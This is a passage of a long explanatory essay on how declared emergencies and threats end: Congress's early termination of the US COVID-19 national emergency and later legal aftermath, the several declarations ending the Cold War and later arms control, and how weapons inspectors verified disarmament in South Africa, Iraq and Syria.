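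The Senate passed it on 29 March by 68 to 23. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 80* lists 45 Republicans, 21 Democrats and two independents in favour. The Congressional Record for that day shows that senators had spent much of the afternoon on energy prices, TikTok and a dispute about military promotions. Roger Marshall of Kansas, who had led the effort in the Senate, was one of four senators allotted five minutes each before the vote. Roll Call's *Senate votes to overturn COVID-19 national emergency order* (2023) reported his argument that an early end would restore checks and balances between Congress and the president.

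Biden had threatened to veto a similar Senate resolution earlier, calling an abrupt end to the powers "a reckless and costly mistake" (Biden, in *Statement of Administration Policy*). This time he let senators know he would sign. His press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, said that agencies had been winding down their emergency measures for two months and that ending the emergency a few weeks early would not disrupt that work. Biden signed the resolution in private on 10 April.

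*Public Law 118-3* (2023) consists of one sentence, which terminates the emergency "pursuant to section 202 of the National Emergencies Act". Some journalists instead cited the Congressional Review Act, which Congress uses to overturn agencies' regulations. They may have mixed up two votes, because the Senate passed a resolution under that Act, about a water pollution rule, on the same day it voted to end the emergency (Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Wednesday, March 29, 2023* (2023)).

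The sentence contains no finding about the disease. Congress ended one of the country's COVID-19 emergencies 31 days before the date the executive had chosen. It applied no epidemiological criterion, and the law did not require one, so the resolution would have been just as valid if deaths had been rising. Deaths had fallen to 1,773 in the week ending 5 April, less than half of Larsen's figure from January, according to NHPR's *Biden ends COVID national emergency after Congress acts* (2023). The fall made an early end easier to defend, but the executive's date did not depend on it either. The two branches disagreed about how much time agencies needed and who should decide. The WHO, by contrast, ended its alert that May only after its committee had compared the disease with a written definition.

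Ending the national emergency a month early had modest effects. The housing department set its programme of paused mortgage payments to close at the end of May, and the veterans' department went back to requiring home visits before it would help pay for carers. The president also lost the standing powers he had invoked under the national emergency, including those to call up military reservists and extend importers' deadlines. No chaos followed, but this hardly tests the White House's warning, because most of it concerned the public health emergency, which still ended on its planned date.

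### Medicaid, the border and the missing data

The largest change that people associate with the end of the emergency, the removal of people from Medicaid, resulted from a separate law. During the pandemic the federal government gave states extra Medicaid money, and in return states kept people enrolled without checking whether they still qualified. In December 2022 Congress set a timetable for unwinding this arrangement that let states begin removing people on 1 April 2023, before either emergency had ended.

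States removed more than 25 million people from Medicaid over the next year and a half, most of them for reasons such as an unreturned form rather than because they had been found ineligible. Some of these people later returned and others joined for the first time, so total enrolment in Medicaid and the related programme for children fell by less, from about 94 million in spring 2023 to about 79 million in late 2024. The White House had been right that many people could lose their cover. But Congress had already fixed the dates, so ending the public health emergency early would probably not have added much to the total.

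The border measure did depend on the public health emergency. Under "Title 42", an order from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), immigration officers had been expelling migrants on public health grounds since March 2020. The underlying statute does not require an emergency, but officials wrote the order to last until the public health emergency expired or the CDC decided otherwise. The Biden administration had already tried to end it, but the Supreme Court and a federal court in Louisiana kept it in place, so it ended only when the emergency lapsed.

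The White House had predicted that a sudden end to Title 42 would bring thousands more migrants into the country each day. After the planned end, the number of people the Border Patrol caught crossing from Mexico fell from about 170,000 in May to about 100,000 in June, then rose to a record of about 250,000 in December. These figures rule out an immediate and lasting surge, but it is hard to say how much the end of Title 42 affected them. The government tightened its asylum rules the same day, and the earlier counts had been inflated because expelled migrants faced no legal penalty for trying again. A week after the change, the Congressional Research Service's *Potential Stafford Act Assistance for Migration Activity* (2023) called the reports mixed and said it was too soon to judge.

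The end of the public health emergency also reduced the information the government received about the disease. Laboratories no longer had to send COVID-19 test results to federal officials, and the CDC stopped publishing a national count of cases. Hospitals had to keep reporting admissions until the end of April 2024. That requirement then lapsed for six months, including during a summer wave of infections, until the government restored it in November. Death certificates and sewage samples still gave a fair picture of the epidemic, but the loss of other data made it harder to judge whether ending the emergency had been wise.

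Closing the Stafford Act declarations caused less argument. FEMA had committed more than $100 billion under them by February 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Closing the Incident Period for the Stafford Act Declaration for the COVID-19* (2023). According to FEMA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Response*, families could still get help with funeral costs long after the closure, until 30 September 2025, a deadline set by an Act of Congress.

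### What is still in force in 2026

The end of the public health emergency in May 2023 did not affect the emergency authorisations of vaccines, tests and treatments. FDA's *FAQs* explain that these depend on separate declarations, which continue until the health secretary terminates them. Eight weeks before the public health emergency lapsed, Becerra amended the finding behind those declarations so that COVID-19 needed only "a significant potential" to become an emergency. The health department could therefore let one emergency expire while maintaining, under another law, that the disease was an emergency or might become one. This was legally consistent, but probably few members of the public understood it.

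The emergency use authorisations have since ended in stages. In August 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary under President Trump, announced that the authorisations for COVID-19 vaccines had ended. The FDA had instead approved updated vaccines from Moderna and Pfizer, but only for people over 65 or at higher risk, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA ends emergency COVID authorisations, issues narrow approvals*. On 29 June 2026 Kennedy determined that circumstances no longer justified emergency use of the remaining products. Authorisations for tests, masks and other devices will end on 26 December 2026 (FDA's *FAQs on Testing for SARS-CoV-2*, 2026), and those for drugs and biological products on 29 June 2027.

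Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports that the department's stated reason was that approved treatments were now broadly available. That is a reason to drop the special power whether or not the disease has become less dangerous. The long notice was meant to give manufacturers time to seek ordinary approval, much as the Biden administration had wanted to give hospitals time in 2023. These declarations remain in force until someone ends them, and they will have lasted more than three years longer than the ones that needed renewal, which were gone by May 2023.

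The protection from lawsuits will last even longer. Under the PREP Act, people generally cannot sue over harm from a covered COVID-19 product unless they can show wilful misconduct. Two days before the public health emergency lapsed, Becerra amended this declaration too, basing it on a "credible risk" of a future emergency. In December 2024 he extended it to the end of 2029 through HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024). Kyrylenko (2026) pointed out in a conservative magazine article, *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains*, that Kennedy's decision left the protection in place. The protection also covers licensed vaccines and approved tests, so it does not depend on the emergency authorisations.

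Courts continue to apply the PREP Act. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that the Act barred claims for negligence and lack of informed consent by the estate of Edward Waters, who had died after a perforated ulcer (Second Circuit's *Waters v. Kory* (2026)). His doctor had prescribed prednisone for COVID-19 without the medicines that guard against ulcers, a side effect of the drug.

Becerra justified the extension by saying that COVID-19 still caused serious illness and death during outbreaks, and that the country needed to keep developing and stockpiling vaccines and treatments. Both are reasonable grounds for preparing. But the absence of a "credible risk" is a very hard condition to meet for ending the protection, because a virus that keeps circulating and evolving can always produce a worse variant. The protection is due to expire, but a future secretary who applied the same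 test could extend it again.

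## Who declared the Cold War over, and did the declaration hold?

No government formally declared the Cold War, so there was no statute to repeal or alert to lift when it ended. It was a rivalry between the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies after the Second World War, and it carried a risk of nuclear war for some forty years. Leaders announced its end several times between 1989 and 1992, and people still disagree about which announcement counted. History.com's *Bush and Gorbachev declare end of Cold War* places the declaration at the Malta summit of December 1989. The International Herald Tribune's headline *East and West Declare The End of Cold War At Paris Conference* (1990) places it in Paris, and the Miller Center's *Bush Meets With Yeltsin* gives the official date as February 1992.

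### Malta, December 1989

George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met on ships off Malta less than a month after the Berlin Wall opened. At their press conference on 3 December 1989, a reporter asked Gorbachev whether the Cold War had ended once and for all. According to the transcript in World History Commons' *Joint Press Conference of President Bush and Chairman Gorbachev* (1989), he replied that both men had concluded that "the world leaves one epoch of cold war and enters another epoch". He called this "just the beginning" of a long road to lasting peace and said that mistrust and the arms race "should be" things of the past. Bush said the two countries stood at the threshold of a new era.

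Neither Gorbachev nor Bush said at the Malta summit that the Cold War was over, and neither would speak for anyone else. Gorbachev told a Czechoslovak journalist not to regard him as a representative of all European countries, and Bush said he could not make arms deals without his allies. They disagreed in front of the press about naval forces and weapons reaching El Salvador. The editorial commentary in Masterpieces of History's *Soviet Transcript of the Malta Summit, December 2-3, 1989* describes the meeting as "symbolically closing the Cold War". That is a reasonable judgement in hindsight, but it goes further than either leader did in public.

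### London and Paris, 1990

The next declaration came from the NATO allies alone. In their *Declaration on a transformed North Atlantic Alliance* (1990), issued in London on 6 July, they proposed that they and the members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact jointly state that they were "no longer adversaries". The friendly gesture was useful to Gorbachev, who was facing a hostile party congress in Moscow and had not yet accepted that a united Germany could belong to NATO. The allies still wrote that nobody could be certain of the future, kept nuclear weapons in Europe, and made changes to their own forces depend on the departure of Soviet troops from Eastern Europe and a treaty on conventional arms.

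In a joint statement in Paris on 19 November, the sixteen members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact declared that a new era was beginning in Europe and that they were no longer adversaries. The *Joint Declaration of Twenty-Two States* (Bush Library, 1990) does not contain the words "Cold War". The signatories affirmed the end of an "era of division and confrontation", which newspapers called the Cold War. The declaration was a political statement that no court could enforce, and the signatories noted that it was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which covers treaties.

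Two days later, 34 states signed the Charter of Paris, including neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland. They declared that "the era of confrontation and division of Europe has ended" and that their relations would from then on be based on respect and cooperation. Much further down in the text, they claimed only that the threat of conflict in Europe had "diminished" (American Presidency Project, *Text of the Charter of Paris for a New Europe*, 1990).

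Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940, had no seat at the conference. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 civilians while seizing the television tower in Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. The declarations had been about relations between the governments that signed them, one of which ruled the people of Vilnius against their will. In June, NATO (1991) nevertheless said that its members had "seen the end of East-West antagonism".

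### Camp David, February 1992

The Soviet Union, one of the two main parties to these statements, dissolved in December 1991. Russia took over its treaty obligations, but the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, went to London and Washington seeking a fresh start. On 30 January 1992 Britain and Russia declared that they had "left behind the period of the Cold War", according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Joint Declaration with the Russian Federation* (1992). Two days later Yeltsin and Bush met at Camp David, the US president's country retreat, and signed a declaration that their countries did not regard each other as potential adversaries.

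*The President's News Conference With President Boris Yeltsin of Russia* (1992), a transcript from the U.S. Government Publishing Office, shows the two presidents describing the end of the Cold War differently. Bush called the meeting "yet another confirmation of the end of the cold war", which implies that it had already ended. Four days earlier he had told Congress that America had won it. Yeltsin treated the declaration as an act that immediately changed the relationship, a performative utterance in J. L. Austin's terms: "From now on we do not consider ourselves to be potential enemies".

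A reporter then asked whether American nuclear weapons would stop being aimed at Russia. Bush said officials would discuss it in Moscow. Another reporter asked why friends needed nuclear weapons at all, and Yeltsin answered that there were still terrorists and irresponsible politicians in the world to restrain. He also warned that if reform in Russia failed, there would be another cold war, another arms race and the same kind of regime that Russians had just got rid of.

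*Nations Declare Peace* (1992), a Los Angeles Times story published in the Roanoke Times, described the United States and Russia as joining "as allies". That overstated what Bush had agreed to. *The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2023) reports that his administration was reluctant to embrace the "deep mutual trust and alliance" that Yeltsin proposed.

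### Why nobody certified the end

All of these declarations came from parties to the conflict. No outside body examined the evidence, as Frank Fenner's commission had for smallpox, and it is hard to see how one could have.

A military threat consists of weapons and the willingness to use them. Inspectors can count weapons, although a government may try to hide some, but they can't inspect willingness. In 1989 Bush's vice-president, Dan Quayle, believed that Gorbachev's reforms were mainly a trick to get the United States to remove the forces that deterred a Soviet attack. Gorbachev's friendly speeches could not prove Quayle wrong, because a government that still had hostile plans and was waiting for a better moment would have made them too.

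Even a sincere leader can only report his own intentions, and his successor may have different ones. Replacing a warhead that inspectors have watched being dismantled takes time and money, while a policy may change in an afternoon. In 1994, for example, Bill Clinton and Yeltsin took up the question Bush had put off at Camp David and agreed to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other's countries. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither side could check the other's targeting.

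Nobody could certify that hostile intentions had ended without predicting what future governments would intend. Nor could anyone certify that the weapons were gone, since both sides still had thousands of nuclear warheads. The declarations depended on people believing that intentions had changed even though the weapons remained.

### What made the words believable

People came to believe the declarations that the Cold War was over, largely because of what the Soviet Union gave up. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by half a million and withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. The following year he let the region's communist governments fall without sending in the army. Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia by the middle of 1991, and the last Russian troops left Germany in August 1994.

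A government planning to attack Western Europe might well talk about friendship, but it would be unlikely to give up the territory and tanks it needed for the attack. If an observer thought there was an even chance that Moscow was still hostile, and that a hostile government was a tenth as likely as a peaceful one to withdraw, seeing the withdrawal should lower the chance of hostility to about 9 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for silent outbreaks. A speech that both kinds of government would make should leave the chance at 50 per cent.

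The same 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on the day of their joint declaration. The treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also limited aircraft and helicopters. Each side could inspect the other's bases, and governments later destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

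Before the signing, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty's limits did not apply. It also claimed that some of its remaining units belonged to the navy and so didn't count. Western governments held up ratification until Moscow gave way in June 1991. As the dispute showed, the joint declaration had settled little by itself, but the treaty was worth having. It gave the NATO countries specific numbers to dispute, and the Soviet Union could resolve the dispute by changing them.

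In 1990 the NATO allies offered to give up nuclear artillery shells in Europe only if the Soviet Union did the same. In July 1991 Bush and Gorbachev signed START, a treaty that limited each country's long-range nuclear forces and provided for detailed inspections. On 27 September Bush went further without a treaty, announcing that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its bombers off alert. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later.

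Neither side could inspect these reciprocal cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had completed all of its share. The cuts were also not purely a sign of trust, because the failed coup in Moscow that August had given Bush reason to fear that a collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its weapons. Still, they removed thousands of the weapons most likely to be used early in a war. The American and Soviet stockpiles together held more than 60,000 warheads in 1986. Today, the United States and Russia are each believed to have a little over 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In *New START on the Brink*, Liang and Kimball (2026) credit the decline to a series of arms control agreements that both Republicans and Democrats supported.

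### The Doomsday Clock

Throughout this period, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published the Doomsday Clock, whose hands are set nearer to midnight when the magazine's experts think the world is nearer to catastrophe. Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded the magazine in 1945, and the clock first appeared in 1947. The magazine's Science and Security Board now sets the time every year, in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The members discuss the year's events and agree on a time without using a formula.

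The Doomsday Clock stood at six minutes to midnight in 1988 and ten in 1990. In late 1991, after START and the September cuts, the Bulletin moved it to 17 minutes, the farthest from midnight it has ever been and beyond the 15 minutes shown on the original dial. AP (2026) also gives 17 minutes as the setting at the end of the Cold War. In January 2026, the board moved the Clock forward four seconds to 85 seconds, the closest to midnight it has ever been (UChicago News, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026).

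Critics object that the Clock measures the opinions of the people who set it. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), called it a propaganda stunt and pointed out that it was further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, than in the much calmer 2007. This was partly because the Bulletin had added climate change to the dangers it considered. It has since added biological threats and artificial intelligence, so the settings of 17 minutes in 1991 and 85 seconds in 2026 do not measure the same thing.

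The Bulletin says that the missile crisis was over in weeks, whereas the Clock is meant to follow slower changes in the danger. It compares its work to a doctor's diagnosis, in which somebody has to weigh the test results. The comparison is a fair defence of using judgement but a weaker defence of moving the hands by four seconds, because nobody can say what evidence would justify four rather than ten. Doctors also find out whether they were wrong more often than the Bulletin does.

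The Doomsday Clock has been more useful as a second opinion on government assessments than as a precise measure of danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists moved the hands closer to midnight again in 1995, when Western governments still described Russia as a partner. But the Bulletin's board has no criteria for declaring a danger over, and no setting on the Clock would indicate that it was.

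### What happened afterwards

Governments acted as though the declarations were true. American defence spending fell from about 6 per cent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 3 per cent by the end of the 1990s, and world military spending fell by roughly a third in the decade after 1988. Some of these cuts began before the declarations. In 1997 NATO and Russia repeated that they did not consider each other adversaries. As late as 2010, two years after Russia's war with Georgia, the allies wrote in their main strategy document that the Euro-Atlantic area was at peace and that they wanted a "true strategic partnership" with Russia.

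Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That June, NATO called Russia "the most significant and direct threat to Allies' security". Russia had stopped taking part in the treaty on conventional forces in 2007 and left it in 2023, after which NATO's members suspended it. World military spending reached a record of about $2.7 trillion in 2024.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces was New START, signed in 2010, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but continued to observe the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump first said this sounded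 like a good idea, then told an interviewer in January that "if it expires, it expires", according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear threats. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no formal American reply to the offer (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

When Bush and Yeltsin declared that their countries were no longer potential enemies, no treaty in force capped their strategic arsenals. The 1972 agreement had expired in 1977, its successor never came into force, and START took effect only in December 1994. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* therefore simplifies a little when it describes the expiry of New START in 2026 as leaving strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. The loss of the treaty is serious mainly because there is so little trust to take its place, and because the inspections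 and data exchanges that informed each side about the other's forces have also ended.

Lewis and Stein (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reported that there was no dialogue six months later (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

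On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and issued a "Declaration toward Peace". In it, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). They set no limits or timetable. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), and the text did not mention the ongoing war in Ukraine. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds for expecting formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Коммерсантъ's *Рябков*, 2026). The statement about nuclear war dates from a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev, when the Cold War was still under way.

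### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the Cold War did end and a different conflict began later. The Soviet Union and its alliance no longer exist, Germany is united, and the contest between communism and capitalism for the rest of the world is over. Russian troops are fighting far to the east of the old front line in Germany. China, with more than 600 warheads and a growing arsenal, has joined the nuclear competition. Thomas Countryman, a former American official, told an audience in February that a three-way arms race could exceed the Cold War's in cost and risk, according to RFE/RL. On this reading, such a race would be a new danger rather than evidence that the old one never ended. Similarly, the second mpox emergency concerned a different strain from the first.

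On the other reading, leaders announced the end too soon. They had dealt with the hostility but not with much of what made it dangerous, including large arsenals ready to launch and the lack of agreement about Russia's place in European security. Some critics blame NATO for expanding eastwards without settling that question, and others blame Western governments for taking Russia's good intentions for granted while its democracy failed. Both groups can cite events in 1992, when Russia proposed an alliance and the United States hesitated, though it had good reason to wonder how long Yeltsin's policies would last.

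The first reading better describes the situation in 1992. For the all-clear to have been false, Russia would have had to be a concealed enemy at the time, which its proposals and withdrawals make very unlikely. The second reading is a fair criticism of what the declarations promised. The signatories of the Charter of Paris pledged not to use force against one another's territory and wrote "henceforth", as if they could answer for every later government. Anyone who permanently cut an army or gave up a weapon because of that pledge was relying on a forecast of how later governments would act.

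Yeltsin was more careful. He told reporters that the Cold War would return if Russian reform failed, which gave other governments a condition they could watch. By the time of the 2010 strategy document, they had plenty of evidence that democratic reform was failing.

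## Can inspectors certify that a country has disarmed?

Inspectors can examine weapons and the materials for making them, but not a government's intentions, so nobody could certify the end of the Cold War. Two international bodies carry out these inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that governments are not turning nuclear material into bombs, which most countries have promised not to do under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which since 1997 has required its members to declare and destroy any chemical weapons they have.

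In arms control, a "declaration" usually means the list of weapons, materials and factories that a government gives inspectors. The inspectors start from that list, and most of what they can report afterwards is about it.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if what it lists is accurate, and complete if the government has left nothing out.

Inspectors can test the correctness of a declaration fairly easily. Suppose a government declares 10,000 chemical shells but has sold 100 of them and put dummies in their place. Inspectors who open 300 shells chosen at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. If they then watch workers destroy the whole stock and check the serial numbers against the list, they can say with confidence that those shells no longer exist.

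These checks would not reveal a shell in a warehouse that the government never mentioned. Inspectors sample at random from a list of where every shell should be, so an unlisted shell has no chance of being chosen. To find it, they need satellite images, documents, an engineer willing to talk or traces of chemicals in the soil, and then permission to follow the lead. As with an undetected outbreak, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of disarmament unless it would probably have found any weapons that remained.

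Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether what countries declared was correct. In the 1980s its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraqi scientists had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that bombs need.) The inspectors' findings about the declared material were accurate, but governments had taken comfort from them while Iraq worked on a weapon.

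In 1997 the IAEA's members responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. If a state has one alongside its ordinary safeguards agreement, the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Its staff must first find no sign that anyone has diverted declared material, and no sign of undeclared material or activities. IAEA (2025) calls evaluating all the available information about a state essential to this process. The conclusion rests partly on a wide search having found no undeclared material or activities, so it is less certain than it sounds.

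According to IAEA figures for 2024, the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both agreements in force. For 61 others, it could say only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. The figures for 2025 were 75 and 63, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Inspectors had seen nothing suspicious in Ukraine, but the war kept them from checking some of the material it had declared, so it did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025.

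### South Africa, 1991–93

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, most of them in the 1980s. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered engineers to dismantle them. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and that autumn gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material, without disclosing that some of it had been used in weapons. The agency's member states, who had just been surprised by the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, asked it to check that the list was complete. A year later the inspectors reported no evidence that anything was missing.

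On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament about the country's nuclear bombs and invited the inspectors to go wherever they wanted. The inspectors then had to establish that South Africa had built only six.

They did this largely by accounting. An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium and splits it into an enriched product and a depleted waste, called tails. Apart from small losses, no uranium-235 disappears on the way:

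uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the tails

Anyone who knows the feed and the tails can therefore calculate how much product the plant must have made, and compare it with what the government has declared. But small errors matter a great deal. If a plant has produced 400 tonnes of tails and the measured share of uranium-235 in them is wrong by 0.01 percentage points, the calculation is out by 40 kilograms of uranium-235, which is more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA uses as its planning figure for one bomb.

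South African operators had not measured their depleted uranium tails very precisely, and the first calculations left a discrepancy. Inspectors reviewed years of daily operating records with the plant's staff until they judged the declared amounts consistent with what the plant could have produced. They also interviewed people from the weapons programme, examined what was left of the bombs, and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari unusable. They couldn't check everything, because the government had destroyed most of its design documents before the announcement. In September 1993 the agency reported finding no indication that usable weapon components remained.

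That verdict has held for more than thirty years. De Klerk had said that South Africa received no nuclear weapons technology or materials from abroad, but evidence emerged that it had traded uranium to Israel for tritium, a gas that can increase the power of a bomb. The trade did not affect the uranium balance. Even so, the IAEA waited until 2010 to draw its broader conclusion about the country, and South Africa still has much of the bombs' uranium, which remains under inspection.

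De Klerk's government wanted people to believe it had disarmed because it hoped to end the country's isolation, and openness helped. A government hiding a seventh bomb would have been foolish to hand over the daily records of the plant that made the uranium, so inspectors could learn something from South Africa's willingness to share them as well as from the records.

### The declared chemical stockpiles

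Destroying the world's declared chemical weapons was a much larger job but easier to verify. Eight countries together declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian or American. OPCW inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they were running and followed each batch from the store to the furnace or reactor.

The Convention gave members until April 2012, including the longest extension it allowed, to destroy their chemical weapons. Ahmet Üzümcü, who became head of the OPCW in 2010, found that Russia and the United States would miss this date and that nobody had the legal power to move it. In *Uzumcu Berlin speech* (2024) he describes "lengthy and sometimes fierce debates", after which member states let the main possessors continue destroying theirs after the deadline in return for more transparency. This was sensible, because treating the two governments as violators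 would not have sped up the destruction and might have given them a reason to stop it.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. On 7 July 2023 workers in Kentucky destroyed the last American munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, and the OPCW confirmed that all declared stockpiles were gone. In *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*, Joanna Roper, the British representative, was careful to say "declared". In March 2024 the OPCW's head referred to a "post-destruction phase" and warned in the same speech of a heightened risk that chemical weapons would re-emerge (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2024)).

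In March 2018, less than six months after the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Russia had never declared any Novichok. If Britain is right, Russia still had chemical weapons, even though the OPCW's statement about its declared stockpile was true. The confirmation also did not cover countries that have never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, including North Korea and Egypt.

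### Iraq, 1991–2007

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors remove or destroy them. Sanctions on Iraq's oil exports would remain until the Council agreed that Iraq had complied, which put the burden of proof on Iraq. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new commission, UNSCOM, handled everything else.

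Iraq declared part of its arsenal. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of the rest, apparently to hide that its declaration had been false, and kept few proper records. When inspectors found out, Iraq had to prove that it no longer had weapons it had previously denied having. It also denied producing biological weapons until 1995, and it released many more documents only after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August. Kamel told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, but after four years of false statements from Iraq, they had little reason to take his word for it.

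UNSCOM nevertheless supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of agent. Its inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and nobody replaced them for almost four years.

Inspectors from a successor body, UNMOVIC, arrived in November 2002. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had run the IAEA when it missed Iraq's bomb programme in the 1980s, led them. By early March 2003 his staff had compiled a long list of unresolved questions. An Iraqi air force document suggested that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had claimed, and the missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Iraq also said it had destroyed 8,500 litres of anthrax in 1991 but could not prove this.

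Speaking about the missing agent, Blix told the Security Council that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", though he could not rule it out. American and British officials tended to treat "unaccounted for" as meaning "hidden". A gap in the records could come from a government hiding bombs or from an air force keeping poor records during an eight-year war.

The inspections themselves provided better evidence. Blix's teams visited about three dozen sites that foreign intelligence services had suggested, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. Someone who was 90 per cent sure at the start that Iraq had hidden weapons, and who gave each tip only a 10 per cent chance of leading to them, should have been about 17 per cent sure after 36 empty sites. This calculation overstates the evidence against hidden weapons, because a government that kept moving them could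 have defeated many visits at once. Still, the failed tips should at least have made governments doubt the intelligence behind them.

On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspections, told the same meeting that his remaining work would take months, not years. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded Iraq on 20 March.

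After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American team of more than a thousand people, searched for the weapons with full access to the country's sites, documents and prisoners. In its final report of September 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no sign of new production. Troops had found about 5,000 chemical shells by 2011, but these dated from before 1991. Saddam had wanted to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. He had also been content to let Iran believe he still had weapons, which made it harder to convince others that he had none.

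The group also heard what had happened to some of the missing anthrax. Iraqi scientists had poured it away in 1991 near one of Saddam's palaces. For years afterwards they were too frightened of him to say where, even though inspectors had asked and a truthful answer would have helped Iraq.

Nobody ever certified that Iraq had disarmed. In June 2007 the Security Council voted 14 to none to end the inspectors' mandate. Russia abstained, complaining that the Council was doing so without a clear answer on whether Iraq had banned weapons. The procedural objection was fair, although by then there was little doubt that Iraq had none. This all-clear came very late for Iraq, which had endured 12 years of severe sanctions, a war and an occupation. Well over 100,000 civilians had died in the violence since 2003.

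### Syria after 2013

Blix's inspectors had been unable to confirm that Iraq's weapons were gone, even though they were. The OPCW was also unable to confirm Syria's declaration, which was false.

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Syria, under President Bashar al-Assad, joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month to avert American air strikes. His government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and the OPCW verified that all the declared chemicals and facilities had been destroyed. In July 2014 the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said in a television interview that "we got 100 percent of the chemical weapons out".

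OPCW inspectors had confirmed only that Syria's declared chemicals were gone, and they were already asking whether the declaration was complete. International investigators later found that Syrian aircraft had attacked the towns of Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun with sarin in March and April 2017, so Assad's government had either kept some of its stock or made more.

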